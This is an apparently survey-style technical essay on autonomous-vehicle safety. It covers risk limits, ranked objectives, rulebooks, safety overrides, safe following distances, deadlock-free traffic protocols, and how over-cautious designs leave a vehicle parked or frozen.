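In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a vehicle under a limit on the risk to everyone on the road. They trained it in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The vehicle earns points for speed, progress and arrival, and loses points for jerky driving, collisions and leaving the road. A separate risk score combines the average risk to all road users, the differences between their risks, and the worst harm anyone might suffer. The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm.

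Under the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a vehicle trained without the cost. Loosening the limit to 0.75 and then 1.0 raised the risk to 0.088 and 0.099, so the limit did control the risk. When Li and Okhrin subtracted the same cost from the reward instead of limiting it, the risk was 0.158. The limit worked better than this penalty, but a larger penalty might have closed the gap.

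The multiplier was not enough by itself. With the limit set at 1.0, only the full version of the vehicle stayed within it by the end of training. Dangerous moments were so rare in the recorded traffic that the cost was close to zero most of the time, so Li and Okhrin had to make the learner revisit the high-cost moments more often. When they removed either this feature or the network's memory of the preceding seconds, the resulting policies exceeded the limit.

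All versions ended training with similar rewards, which suggests that the limit reduced the vehicle's progress only slightly, though this evidence is indirect because the reward combines arrival with speed and comfort. In one test scene, a cyclist rides ahead of the vehicle on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The full version stays behind the cyclist until the scene ends, while the other versions try to overtake. Staying behind was sensible in this traffic but would be too cautious on an empty road.

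A limit of 0.6 is also hard for anyone outside the project to interpret, because it applies to a combination of average risk, fairness and worst-case harm. A regulator, for example, could not convert it into collisions per kilometre.

### Choosing the limit

Someone still has to choose d, and a common suggestion is to compare the vehicle with a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that people have one fatal accident in about 48 million km, or about 0.4 per million trips of 20 km. If one collision in 200 is fatal, as assumed earlier, people have about 80 collisions per million trips.

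The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver is a better standard. If careful drivers have half as many collisions, the limit would be 40 in a million. Hasty driving, at 10 in a million, is well below that. Because the limited objective doesn't reward reducing risk below the limit, the vehicle would always drive hastily, even though nobody had decided that the extra arrivals were worth the extra collisions.

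A designer can avoid this by combining a limit on risk with a penalty for it, C. With a limit of 40 in a million and C = 50,000, the vehicle drives carefully on every trip, because the penalty for the extra risk outweighs the benefit of hasty driving. The limit guards against a badly chosen penalty. With C at 1,000 and a limit of 5 in a million, the penalty would be too small to deter hasty driving, but the limit would prevent it on more than half the trips.

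A very strict limit can increase the number of collisions on the road. Under a limit of 0.5 in a million, the vehicle refuses 500,000 of a million trips. If the refused passengers drive themselves at a risk of 80 in a million, they would have 40 collisions, compared with 0.5 if the vehicle had driven them. The vehicle's designer might still prefer the strict limit because the vehicle's own collision record would look better. A regulator should also count the collisions on the refused trips.

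The limit should also grow with distance. Careful driving has a risk of 0.05 in a million per kilometre, so a 200 km trip has a risk of 10 in a million. Under a fixed limit of 1 in a million per trip, the vehicle would have to refuse nine out of ten such trips, even though it drives no worse on them than on short ones.

This arithmetic doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable to the pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to share the road with the vehicle. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who were engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy, argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. Their argument also applies to d.

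### Putting safety first

A lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. With safety first and arrival second, the vehicle compares the probabilities of collision and considers arrival only if they are equal. Parking has a collision probability of 0 and careful driving has a probability of 1 in a million, so the vehicle parks. It would still park even if careful driving got it to its destination on every trip, or had a collision probability of 1 in a trillion.

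Reversing the order so that arrival comes first does not help. The vehicle then drives hastily because its chance of arriving is 99.5% rather than 98%, and it would do so even if hasty driving had a thousand times as many collisions.

The usual fix is to allow a tolerance on the first objective. If the designer treats all risks up to 1 in a million as equal, parking and careful driving tie on safety, and careful driving is chosen because it arrives more often. With a tolerance of 10 in a million, hasty driving is best. With a tolerance of 5, the best policy is again the mixture with 4 hasty trips in 9. The constrained problem gives the same results when d equals the tolerance, so the tolerance is a risk limit. A designer who ranks the objectives to avoid putting a number on acceptable risk therefore still has to choose a number, or the vehicle will not drive.

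The two approaches can differ when every option is dangerous. Suppose a sensor fails 5 km into the trip and help is 10 minutes away. The risk is 2 in a million for stopping in the emergency lane, 2.4 for the lay-by, 4 for the next exit and 15 for finishing the trip. A fixed limit of 1 in a million rules out all of them and gives the vehicle no guidance. A designer can instead set a tolerance above the risk of the safest available option. A tolerance of 1 in a million then allows any risk up to 3 in a million, so the vehicle can choose between the emergency lane and the lay-by. On an ordinary trip the safest option is parking, at zero risk, so the fixed limit and the tolerance give the same result.

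The extra risk allowed at each decision can add up over a trip. If the vehicle decides once a second and may accept an extra risk of 0.01 in a million each time, it can accumulate 7.2 in a million over a 720-second trip. To keep the total within 1 in a million, the tolerance per decision can be at most about 0.0014 in a million.

### Two vehicles trained on ranked objectives

Li and Czarnecki (2018) used this kind of tolerance in an early driving experiment, described in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a vehicle to cross a simulated intersection of a major and a minor road. Its objectives, in order, were to avoid impossible lane changes, avoid collisions, follow the rules on right of way and turning lanes, and drive fast and comfortably. For each objective in turn, the vehicle discarded the actions that were clearly worse than the best one left,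 then judged the rest by the next objective.

The vehicle lost 1 point on safety for a collision, or for being less than three seconds from one with the gap closing. During training, an action could score up to 0.2 points below the safest one and still count as good enough. Li and Czarnecki show that the loss over a whole drive is then at most 0.2 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this is 2 points, twice the penalty for a collision, so the guarantee alone would rule out very little. They adjusted this 0.2 tolerance by hand before the final test.

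| Training method | Drives with a collision | Failures to yield | Turning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives, with a separate estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The results come from 1,000 random drives per method. Ranking the objectives cut collisions by two thirds, and the separate estimates cut the remaining collisions by two thirds. Li and Czarnecki tried several weightings for the single score without finding a much better one, but they accept that one may exist. The vehicle with the weighted score once seemed to be improving, until videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear. Even the best vehicle crashed on about one drive in 28, so the results compare training methods but do not show that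 any of the vehicles drives safely.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a vehicle on a simulated road with obstacles, ranking a safety objective above a task objective. The vehicle arrived reliably, but a weighted score taken from its training did not reproduce the result. The ranking works through a multiplier, which rises when the vehicle's safety results are worse than their recent average by more than a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks to zero during training, and starting with a larger one gives the vehicle a chance to explore before it settles into excessive caution.

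Over three training runs, the ranked vehicle avoided crashes on 98.7% of drives and reached the end of the road equally often. This is compatible with the argument that a strict ranking makes the vehicle park, because the designers had put part of the task into the safety objective by including a penalty for driving below 20 km/h. A stopped car loses 0.7 points per step and can earn at most 0.625 for its position on the road, so parking scores worse on safety than driving slowly in the right lane. The vehicle averaged 20.8 km/h, barely above the minimum, and needed 998 of the 1,100 available steps to arrive.

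Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained a new vehicle on the weighted sum, using the final safety weight of 5.7 against 1 for the task. The vehicle never crashed, but it drove at 7.5 km/h, according to their table of results, and ran out of time before the second obstacle. They attribute the low speed to the speed penalty. At 10 km/h the penalty is only 0.35 points per step, less than the 0.625 that a car can earn by staying centred in the right lane, so the vehicle gained safety points by going slowly.

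The three-policy table suggests another reason not to reuse a final multiplier as a fixed weight. With a risk limit of 0.5 in a million, the correct multiplier is 980,000, which gives parking and careful driving the same score. A vehicle trained with this multiplier as a fixed weight can therefore park on every trip and still get the highest possible score. The risk limit in the constrained problem determines how often the vehicle drives, which the fixed weight alone can't do.

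A third vehicle, with the same weights but on a more complex road, reached the end on 98% of drives at an average of 33 km/h. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues conclude that their method has "effectively built a safe environment", since all the vehicles rarely crashed. A vehicle that never left the start would also meet that standard. They recognise that the slow vehicle was too cautious and plan to increase the speed penalty. Their experiments had no random events, so a busy road could give different results.

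### Rulebooks for driving

Real driving involves far more than two objectives, and designers may not want to rank every pair of them. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for such cases. Each rule assigns every possible course of events a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rule against harming people, for example, can use the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook ranks the rules, but can also give two rules equal rank or leave their order open.

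Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A violates more than B, A violates some higher-ranked rule less. If every rule has its own rank, this comparison gives a lexicographic order. If all rules have equal rank, the designer can combine them in a weighted sum. A rulebook can therefore use both methods, for example by giving human safety strict priority and combining comfort and travel time in a weighted sum at a lower rank.

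In one example, an obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane. The vehicle can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rule against remaining blocked ranks above lane keeping, clearance from obstacles and path length, so stopping is the worst option. The rulebook does not determine whether the vehicle should squeeze past or cross the line until a designer ranks lane keeping against clearance. In planning experiments, the vehicle crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

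A designer can move progress up the ranking if it is one of the rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists "reach the goal" as a possible rule. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests with ranked rules, includes a progress rule. It can rank above rules of the road for an ambulance on duty, which might have to drive against the traffic. For an ordinary taxi, Censi and colleagues sketch a ranking with human safety at the top and progress near the bottom. At the time, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

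Each rule in the original rulebooks scores a definite course of events. Any predicted drive without a collision scores zero on the collision rule, so driving ties with parking and the lower rules decide. If the top rule measured the probability of harm instead, a taxi would never leave the depot. The rulebooks still tolerate some risk, but this tolerance is implicit in the prediction. A planner that considers only the most likely course of events treats a risk of one in a million the same as one in a thousand.

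Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, makes the tolerance explicit. Each rule gets a measure of risk and a threshold, and the vehicle counts only the excess:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

A limit on the probability of collision, with a performance objective ranked below it, is then a rulebook with two levels. Unlike a plain limit, the rulebook also determines the choice when no option meets the threshold, by selecting the one that exceeds it least. After the sensor failure, with a threshold of 1 in a million, the excess per million is 1 for the emergency lane, 1.4 for the lay-by, 3 for the exit and 14 for finishing the trip, so the vehicle stops in the emergency lane.

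Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much depends on the measure of risk. A car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The probability that one of them steps into the road is 0.001 if the car keeps its speed, but rises to 0.01 if it slows gently, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. The violation is the square of the speed at impact, which is 225 without braking and 175 after gentle braking. The car can also avoid a collision by braking hard enough to stop in time, or by keeping its speed and moving a metre sideways.

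If the rulebook allows a collision probability of 0.001, the car drives on. Under any stricter limit it has to stop or move sideways, and it stops unless the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of one metre. Slowing gently has an expected violation of 1.75, almost eight times the 0.225 for keeping speed. But averaged over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, the violation is 175 for slowing gently and 225 for keeping speed, so slowing is less risky by that measure. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no single choice is best under every measure and threshold.

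Finding the best policy under such a rulebook is difficult when the only way to learn a policy's risk is to simulate it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides the possible settings of a policy into boxes and measures the risk at the centre of each. If the risk at the centre is 3 in a million and differs by at most 1 in a million elsewhere in the box, every policy in the box has a risk between 2 and 4 in a million. The whole box then passes a threshold of 5 in a million, and the algorithm moves on to the next rule, but a threshold of 2.5 falls within the range, so the algorithm has to divide the box further. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated motorway merge with rules for collisions, hard braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort. The risk bounds depend on knowing in advance how quickly the risk can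 change with the settings, which is hard to establish for real traffic.

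## Overriding unsafe actions without leaving the vehicle stuck

With a weighted score, a risk limit or a ranking, a single policy handles both safety and arrival. Designers can also split the work between two components. A planner, often a learned one, proposes actions to get the vehicle to its destination. A safety override checks each proposed action against a model of the road and intervenes only when it cannot verify that the action is safe.

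The main advantage is that engineers have to prove only the override correct, so they can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proof. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, demonstrated this with a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner accelerated their test car, a BMW 7 Series, towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the override stopped the car just in front of it.

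But an override enforces only a safety property. It does not guarantee arrival, which is a liveness property. Arrival depends on whether the planner proposes useful actions and the override allows enough of them.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts overrides by how they handle actions they cannot verify as safe. In action replacement, the override substitutes either a random verified action or the output of a fail-safe controller, which might simply brake. In action projection, it executes the verified action closest to the one proposed. In action masking, the override determines which actions it can verify before the planner proposes one, and the planner chooses only from those.

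Suppose the planner proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² towards a slow lorry, but the override can verify only braking between 2 and 6 m/s². A fail-safe controller might brake at 6 m/s². A random verified action would brake at 4 m/s² on average, and projection would brake at 2 m/s². With masking, the planner would pick the action it rates highest within the verified range. Braking at 6 m/s² loses the most time and gives the driver behind the least warning.

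Replacement is the easiest to build, because the override needs only one verified action. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution. Projection also tends to keep the vehicle near the limit of what the override can verify as safe, so a few unsafe proposals in a row leave very few safe options.

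Masking requires the whole set of verified actions. This set is easy to find if the planner chooses from a short list, such as "keep lane", "change lane" and "brake", but difficult if it can choose any steering angle and acceleration. In a 2022 comparison by Wang, who co-wrote the survey, a vehicle with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection. Krasowski and colleagues suspect this was because the vehicle with masking had only three actions to choose from.

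All three methods rely on the same argument. The vehicle starts in a state with at least one verified action, and every verified action leads only to states that also have at least one. By induction, the vehicle never runs out of verified actions. The argument does not require these actions to bring the vehicle closer to its destination, so it also holds for a vehicle that stands still at every step.

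### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the learner had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a four-rotor drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The researchers combined the overrides with five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times.

Learners with an override never violated the safety requirements, while those without one still did so after their performance had stopped improving. On the quadrotor task, the harder of the two, replacing unsafe actions with random verified ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods with the least intervention. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

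The researchers also tried deducting points whenever the learner triggered the override, which produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. The average reward even exceeded that of the learners without an override. The penalty probably helps because a learner without it receives the reward for the override's corrected action, so little discourages it from proposing unsafe ones.

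These results provide little evidence about whether an overridden vehicle would reach its destination, because both tasks reward the learner for staying at a fixed point. An override that keeps a drone in place helps with that task, but it would prevent a car from arriving.

On the road, the penalty could also backfire by teaching the vehicle to stay parked. Suppose arrival earns 1 point, each intervention subtracts 0.01 points, and the override intervenes 150 times per trip. Completing the trip then scores −0.5, while staying parked scores 0. The learner can avoid most interventions by driving better if they respond to unsafe proposals, but only by driving less if they are false alarms. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other settings and could fail altogether if the learner exploits it in an unintended way.

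### A verified way out of every plan

A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h may already be unable to brake in time. An override therefore has to check what the vehicle can still do after an action. Pek and Althoff require every plan to include a fail-safe trajectory, which is a path to a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Such states include standing in a suitable place and following another car at a safe distance.

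The planner first calculates an intended trajectory, assuming that other road users will behave in the most likely way. The override then calculates every position they could legally reach. It looks for the last moment on the intended trajectory when the vehicle could still avoid all these positions, and plans a braking or swerving manoeuvre from there. If it finds such a manoeuvre, the vehicle may follow the intended trajectory up to that moment.

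Normally the planner and override produce a new verified plan before the vehicle has to use the fail-safe trajectory from the last one. If they don't, the vehicle carries out that trajectory and returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes the check. The safety proof starts with a vehicle at a standstill, which stays where it is if its first plan fails the check.

In one of 127 driving experiments, a simulated car cut in ahead of the test car and braked hard. The fail-safe trajectory took the test car onto the shoulder. The manoeuvre started as late as possible, so the override did not interfere with normal driving until it was needed.

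To find out how often the override would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving a 17 km commuter route near Munich four times and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They judged 47 of the failures justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead, and the other 54 were false alarms.

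Most of the false alarms (33) occurred because the override had no right-of-way rules. For example, when the test car turned right, the override accounted for the possibility that an oncoming car would turn left into the same road. The optimisation software caused another 14, and a single car that drove into a parking area outside the map caused 7.

The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that passengers would hardly have noticed. But the test driver kept driving each time, so we can't tell from the recordings what would have happened if the car had braked. At a junction, another driver might have taken the gap, and the next plan might have failed too. The test driver also had the right of way on most of the route, so a trip with more turns across traffic would probably cause more false alarms.

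### How the stop returns

An override never approves an unsafe action if its model of the road is correct, but it rejects some safe ones. The more cautious the model, the more safe actions the override rejects. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative check would leave a vehicle only trivial actions, such as "standing still at the side of the road forever".

The effect of false alarms depends on what the vehicle does after each one. In the Munich recording, about 0.9% of the checks were false alarms. At that rate, a vehicle that checks four times per second would have about 25 false alarms on the 720-second motorway trip. If each one delayed the vehicle by 1.75 seconds, it would arrive about 44 seconds late.

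If every intervention stops the vehicle until a person restarts the software, as with the test vehicle of Krook and colleagues, one false alarm ends the trip. To complete 98% of its trips, the vehicle could have a false alarm on at most 7 checks in a million, less than a thousandth of the rate in Munich. This calculation treats false alarms as independent. Real ones come in clusters, but even a few clusters per trip would be too many. It is probably easier to let the vehicle recover from a false alarm than to make the override a thousand times more accurate.

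Recovery is hardest from a standstill. The override can easily verify that staying put is safe, but to verify that setting off is safe, it has to predict how other road users will move. If it replaces every attempt to set off with braking, the vehicle remains stationary and the next attempt fails for the same reason. The braking fallback then becomes the vehicle's normal behaviour, even though each decision was correct according to the model.

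Braking may itself be unsafe, because a car that stops halfway across a junction could be in the path of crossing traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff do not accept the safety guarantee of one override for learned planners at intersections because it assumes that braking is always safe.

Wang and Althoff's override changes an unsafe trajectory to the closest safe one, and the planner then continues towards the destination. They report that in tests on recorded highway traffic, this guaranteed safety without impairing the learned planner's performance. A designer who wants the vehicle to arrive should prefer this kind of fallback wherever one exists and use a full stop only when nothing else passes the safety check.

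### The freezing robot problem

A vehicle can also get stuck because it underestimates how much room it will have. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this problem in robots that move through crowds. In a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then freezes or makes unnecessary detours, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

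A vehicle can get stuck partly because its predictions of where people will be grow more uncertain over time. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the starting point after one second, and within 7.5 metres after five. In the vehicle's prediction, a single pedestrian can therefore block a whole street.

The same happens on a motorway. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that might brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere within a 5-metre stretch after one second and a 45-metre stretch after three. Wang and Althoff consider such worst-case predictions suitable for short planning horizons but impractical for long ones. They narrow the range of positions by predicting only movements that obey traffic rules.

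Trautman and Krause argued that the solution is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. More accurate predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem, because the gaps in a dense crowd may be too narrow for the robot even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through because others step aside for them. The joint prediction includes people making room because it gives a low probability to futures in which any two of them, or one of them and the robot, come very close. The planner can then find a path.

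A vehicle joining a motorway needs the same kind of prediction. If it predicts that drivers in the next lane will hold their speed whatever it does, it may wait a long time for a large enough gap. If it predicts that a driver will slow down slightly when it signals and moves over, it can use many more gaps.

The prediction that another driver will make room can be wrong, for example if the driver is looking at a phone. Pek and Althoff's separation of intended and fail-safe trajectories can limit this risk. The vehicle can plan its intended trajectory on the assumption that the other driver will cooperate, but its fail-safe trajectory has to work even if the driver does not. The vehicle can then start moving towards the gap and return to its own lane if no room appears. It has to wait only if it would lose the ability to turn back before it could detect the driver's reaction.

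### How much distance counts as safe

An override on a motorway needs to know how closely the vehicle may follow another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety answers this with a formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst case they regard as reasonable, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard and the car behind even accelerates until it responds. The minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

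where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b₁ the braking that the car behind can guarantee, and b₂ the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

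Suppose that both cars travel at 30 m/s. With a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking by the car ahead of 8 m/s², the formula gives

d = 30 + 1 + 32² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and own braking of 6 m/s², it gives

d = 15 + 0.25 + 31² / 12 − 56.25 = 39.08 metres

The next table varies one assumption at a time.

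| Response time | Own braking | Braking by the car ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | Instant stop | 159 m |

Better braking shortens the distance more than a faster response does. But the vehicle must be able to brake that hard, and on a wet or icy road it may not be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore allow different values for different road conditions.

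The distance also determines how many cars a lane can carry. At this speed, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,000 an hour if the gap between them is 103 metres, and about 2,450 if it is 39 metres.

Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. Suppose a car moves into the 103-metre gap, leaves 50 metres between itself and the vehicle behind, and continues at 30 m/s. The vehicle behind must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again, slowing from 108 km/h to about 87 km/h. In dense traffic this could happen every few minutes. Under the assumptions that give a 39-metre gap, the same manoeuvre would require no braking.

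This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demand usefulness as well as safety. They expect that overly defensive vehicles would confuse human drivers and that companies could not deploy them in large numbers. If a designer assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly, the rule is almost certain to prevent rear-end collisions, but traffic cannot flow normally. Assuming gentler braking improves the flow, but the proof then fails whenever a driver brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these braking values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

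Pek and Althoff object that other drivers may not follow the common-sense rules on which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* criticizes the model for comparing the vehicle with each other car separately and not holding it responsible for collisions between two others. If the vehicle brakes repeatedly, the driver behind it may brake too, and a third car may then run into the second. The objection applies to overrides because every false alarm can cause unnecessary braking.

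### Assertive lane changes

Two rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety appear to conflict when a vehicle is trying to change lanes. The first is that a driver should not take right of way that others have not given. The second is that the vehicle should not wait for a perfect gap. If no driver makes room, the vehicle seems to have to break one of these rules.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis* examines the conflict using a logic of obligations that represents the future as a tree. Each branch is a possible course of events, and each action keeps some branches open and closes others. In this logic, a vehicle ought to bring about whatever all its best available actions guarantee.

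In the analysis, the vehicle can have both obligations only if its best action now leaves open at least one branch in which it later enters the lane without right of way. At some later moment, the vehicle must also still be able to choose an action that closes this branch, and the designer must rate that action higher.

On the road, the vehicle signals and moves towards the lane marking before it knows whether the other driver will let it in. If the driver slows down, the vehicle completes the lane change; otherwise it moves back. An override that rejected every action that could be followed by a violation would never let the vehicle start the lane change, so it has to check whether the vehicle will still be able to move back afterwards.

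### Deadlock between polite vehicles

The rule that nobody may take the right of way has another gap, because every vehicle can obey it while traffic stands still. *A Deontic Logic Analysis* therefore adds a requirement that somebody must receive the right of way. It treats this as an obligation of the whole group, because no single vehicle can fulfil it alone.

A simple example is a four-way junction where every driver has to give way to the car on the right. If four cars arrive at the same time, each waits for the one on its right and none can move. This is called a deadlock. Human drivers usually resolve it by waving or edging forward. Four vehicles with identical software could wait until something outside the software intervenes.

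More caution makes the deadlock more likely, because vehicles that wait whenever another might move will wait for each other. To break the deadlock, the four vehicles need a rule that treats them differently. Better sensors would not help, since each vehicle already has the exact positions of the others.

Random choice can break a deadlock between vehicles. Suppose that two vehicles face each other at a narrow bridge and each sets off with a probability of one half every second. Each second, there is a 50% chance that exactly one sets off and the other lets it pass. If both set off, they stop and try again. The deadlock lasts two seconds on average, and the probability that it lasts longer than ten is about one in a thousand. But when both set off, they move towards each other, so the override must be able to stop them in time.

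A fixed order, for example by serial number, avoids these false starts. It can, however, cause starvation, in which traffic as a whole keeps moving but a low-ranked vehicle never gets its turn because higher-ranked ones keep arriving.

### Proving that every vehicle arrives

Cai and colleagues designed their traffic protocol to rule out deadlock and starvation. Each vehicle counts how many times in a row it has failed to make progress. When vehicles want to make conflicting moves, such as a lane change into a space that another is about to enter, the one with the highest count goes first. Serial numbers break ties. The count returns to zero when the vehicle moves forward, so a vehicle that keeps failing to progress will eventually have the highest count.

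The protocol's safety proof relies on a backup plan, which is to come to a full stop. Every vehicle has this option at the start, and the protocol allows an action only if it causes no collision and leaves the option open to all vehicles, including the one acting. Every vehicle therefore still has it at the next step.

Progress needs a separate proof, which starts where vehicles leave the road network. The vehicle closest to its exit has no vehicle in its way, so it eventually leaves. The one behind it can then move up, and so on until the whole stretch of road has cleared. The same reasoning then applies to the stretches that lead into this one, and to those further back.

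The argument breaks down if the stretches form a loop, as they do around a city block. If vehicles fill the loop completely, each waits for the one in front and none can move. The proof excludes this by requiring

N < M − 1

where N is the number of vehicles in the whole network and M is the number of spaces in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If the smallest loop has 40 spaces, the guarantee covers at most 38 vehicles in the entire city. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative, because it allows for the worst possible distribution of vehicles and destinations.

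The other assumptions are also far from ordinary traffic. Every vehicle follows the protocol, has access to the intentions of nearby vehicles and can read their counts without communication errors. All intersections have traffic lights, and the red phases last long enough for waiting vehicles to change lanes. There are no pedestrians or cyclists, and no road has more than two lanes in each direction. A human driver has no count to read, so a robotaxi could not use the method in mixed traffic without a substitute, such as an estimate of how long each car has been waiting.

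In simulations on three road maps, with 100 runs of 250 time steps on each, the vehicles never collided or deadlocked, even when there were more of them than the proof allows. By the end of the runs, 77% had arrived on a straight road, 36% in a grid of small city blocks and 43% in a grid of large ones. New vehicles entered throughout, so many of the rest had probably just run out of time. But the proof guarantees only that each vehicle eventually arrives, not how long it takes, which would also matter to a passenger.

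### Rules for leaving a stop

An override should not stop the vehicle where the same override will then prevent it from leaving. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a stationary car may not set off while it is closer to the car ahead than the safe distance. For a car with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², that distance is 1.5 metres when both cars are stationary. In the single-lane version of the model, where cars neither steer nor reverse, a vehicle that stops 1 metre behind a broken-down lorry therefore cannot move until the lorry does. A designer can prevent this by having the vehicle stop further back, with enough room to steer around the obstacle.

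A vehicle in the emergency lane should gather speed before it moves over, if the lane ahead is clear, because it then needs a smaller gap in traffic. Suppose the next car in the traffic lane approaches at 30 m/s, and its driver responds in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s². Under the safe-distance formula, that car must be at least 159 metres behind if the vehicle pulls out from a standstill, 134 metres if it pulls out at 20 m/s, and 103 metres at 30 m/s. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 225 metres of emergency lane to reach 30 m/s.

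The designer also has to decide how large a gap in the traffic the vehicle should wait for. If cars pass at random at an average rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

wait = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

The wait grows exponentially with the size of the gap. The next table assumes 1,200 cars an hour, so q is one third. It gives all risks in collisions per million cases and uses the earlier figures of 0.1 for each minute in the emergency lane and 0.75 for rejoining the traffic, which here applies to a 10-second gap. The rejoining risks for the other gaps are also invented.

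| Required gap | Average wait | Risk while waiting | Risk of rejoining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8 seconds | 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 10 s | 71 seconds | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 15 s | 7 minutes | 0.71 | 0.3 | 1.01 |
| 20 s | 39 minutes | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

An override that checks only the risk of the manoeuvre would select the 20-second gap, which has the highest total risk of the four. The 10-second gap has the lowest total risk and gets the passengers moving after about a minute. To select the 10-second gap, the override has to treat waiting as an action with its own risk.

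Human drivers often accept smaller gaps the longer they wait, but the vehicle in this example has no reason to. If cars pass at random, having already waited ten minutes does not change how much longer it should expect to wait, so the smallest gap it should accept stays the same. That gap should change only if conditions do, such as when darkness makes the emergency lane more dangerous.

A very long wait, however, may mean that the vehicle's estimates are wrong. With an average wait of 71 seconds, a wait of ten minutes would be very rare. Traffic may be much denser than estimated, or a dirty sensor may be reporting cars that are not there. The vehicle should then check its sensors and measure the traffic again. If it still cannot leave, it should look for another way out, such as driving slowly along the emergency lane to the next exit where that is allowed, and ask a remote assistant for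 help before waiting adds more risk than it could avoid.

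## Testing that neither safety nor arrival was given up

Engineers can prove that an override is correct for its model of the road, but the proof does not show how well that model fits real traffic or how often the finished vehicle arrives. They therefore have to test the whole vehicle for both safety and arrival. They should first run the same tests on a vehicle that does nothing.

### The do-nothing policy as a baseline

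A parked car scores perfectly on collisions, traffic rules, hard braking and comfort, so a good score on any of these measures cannot show that a vehicle is useful. Testers still need these measures because they can reveal that a vehicle is dangerous, but they also need at least one that a parked car fails, such as the share of trips that reach the destination before a deadline.

A second version of the policy, which sets off and then stops for good at the first opportunity, is also worth running. Some measures give partial credit for an incomplete trip, so this version can score better than a car that never leaves. It also has a collision rate per kilometre, which is undefined for a car that covers no distance.

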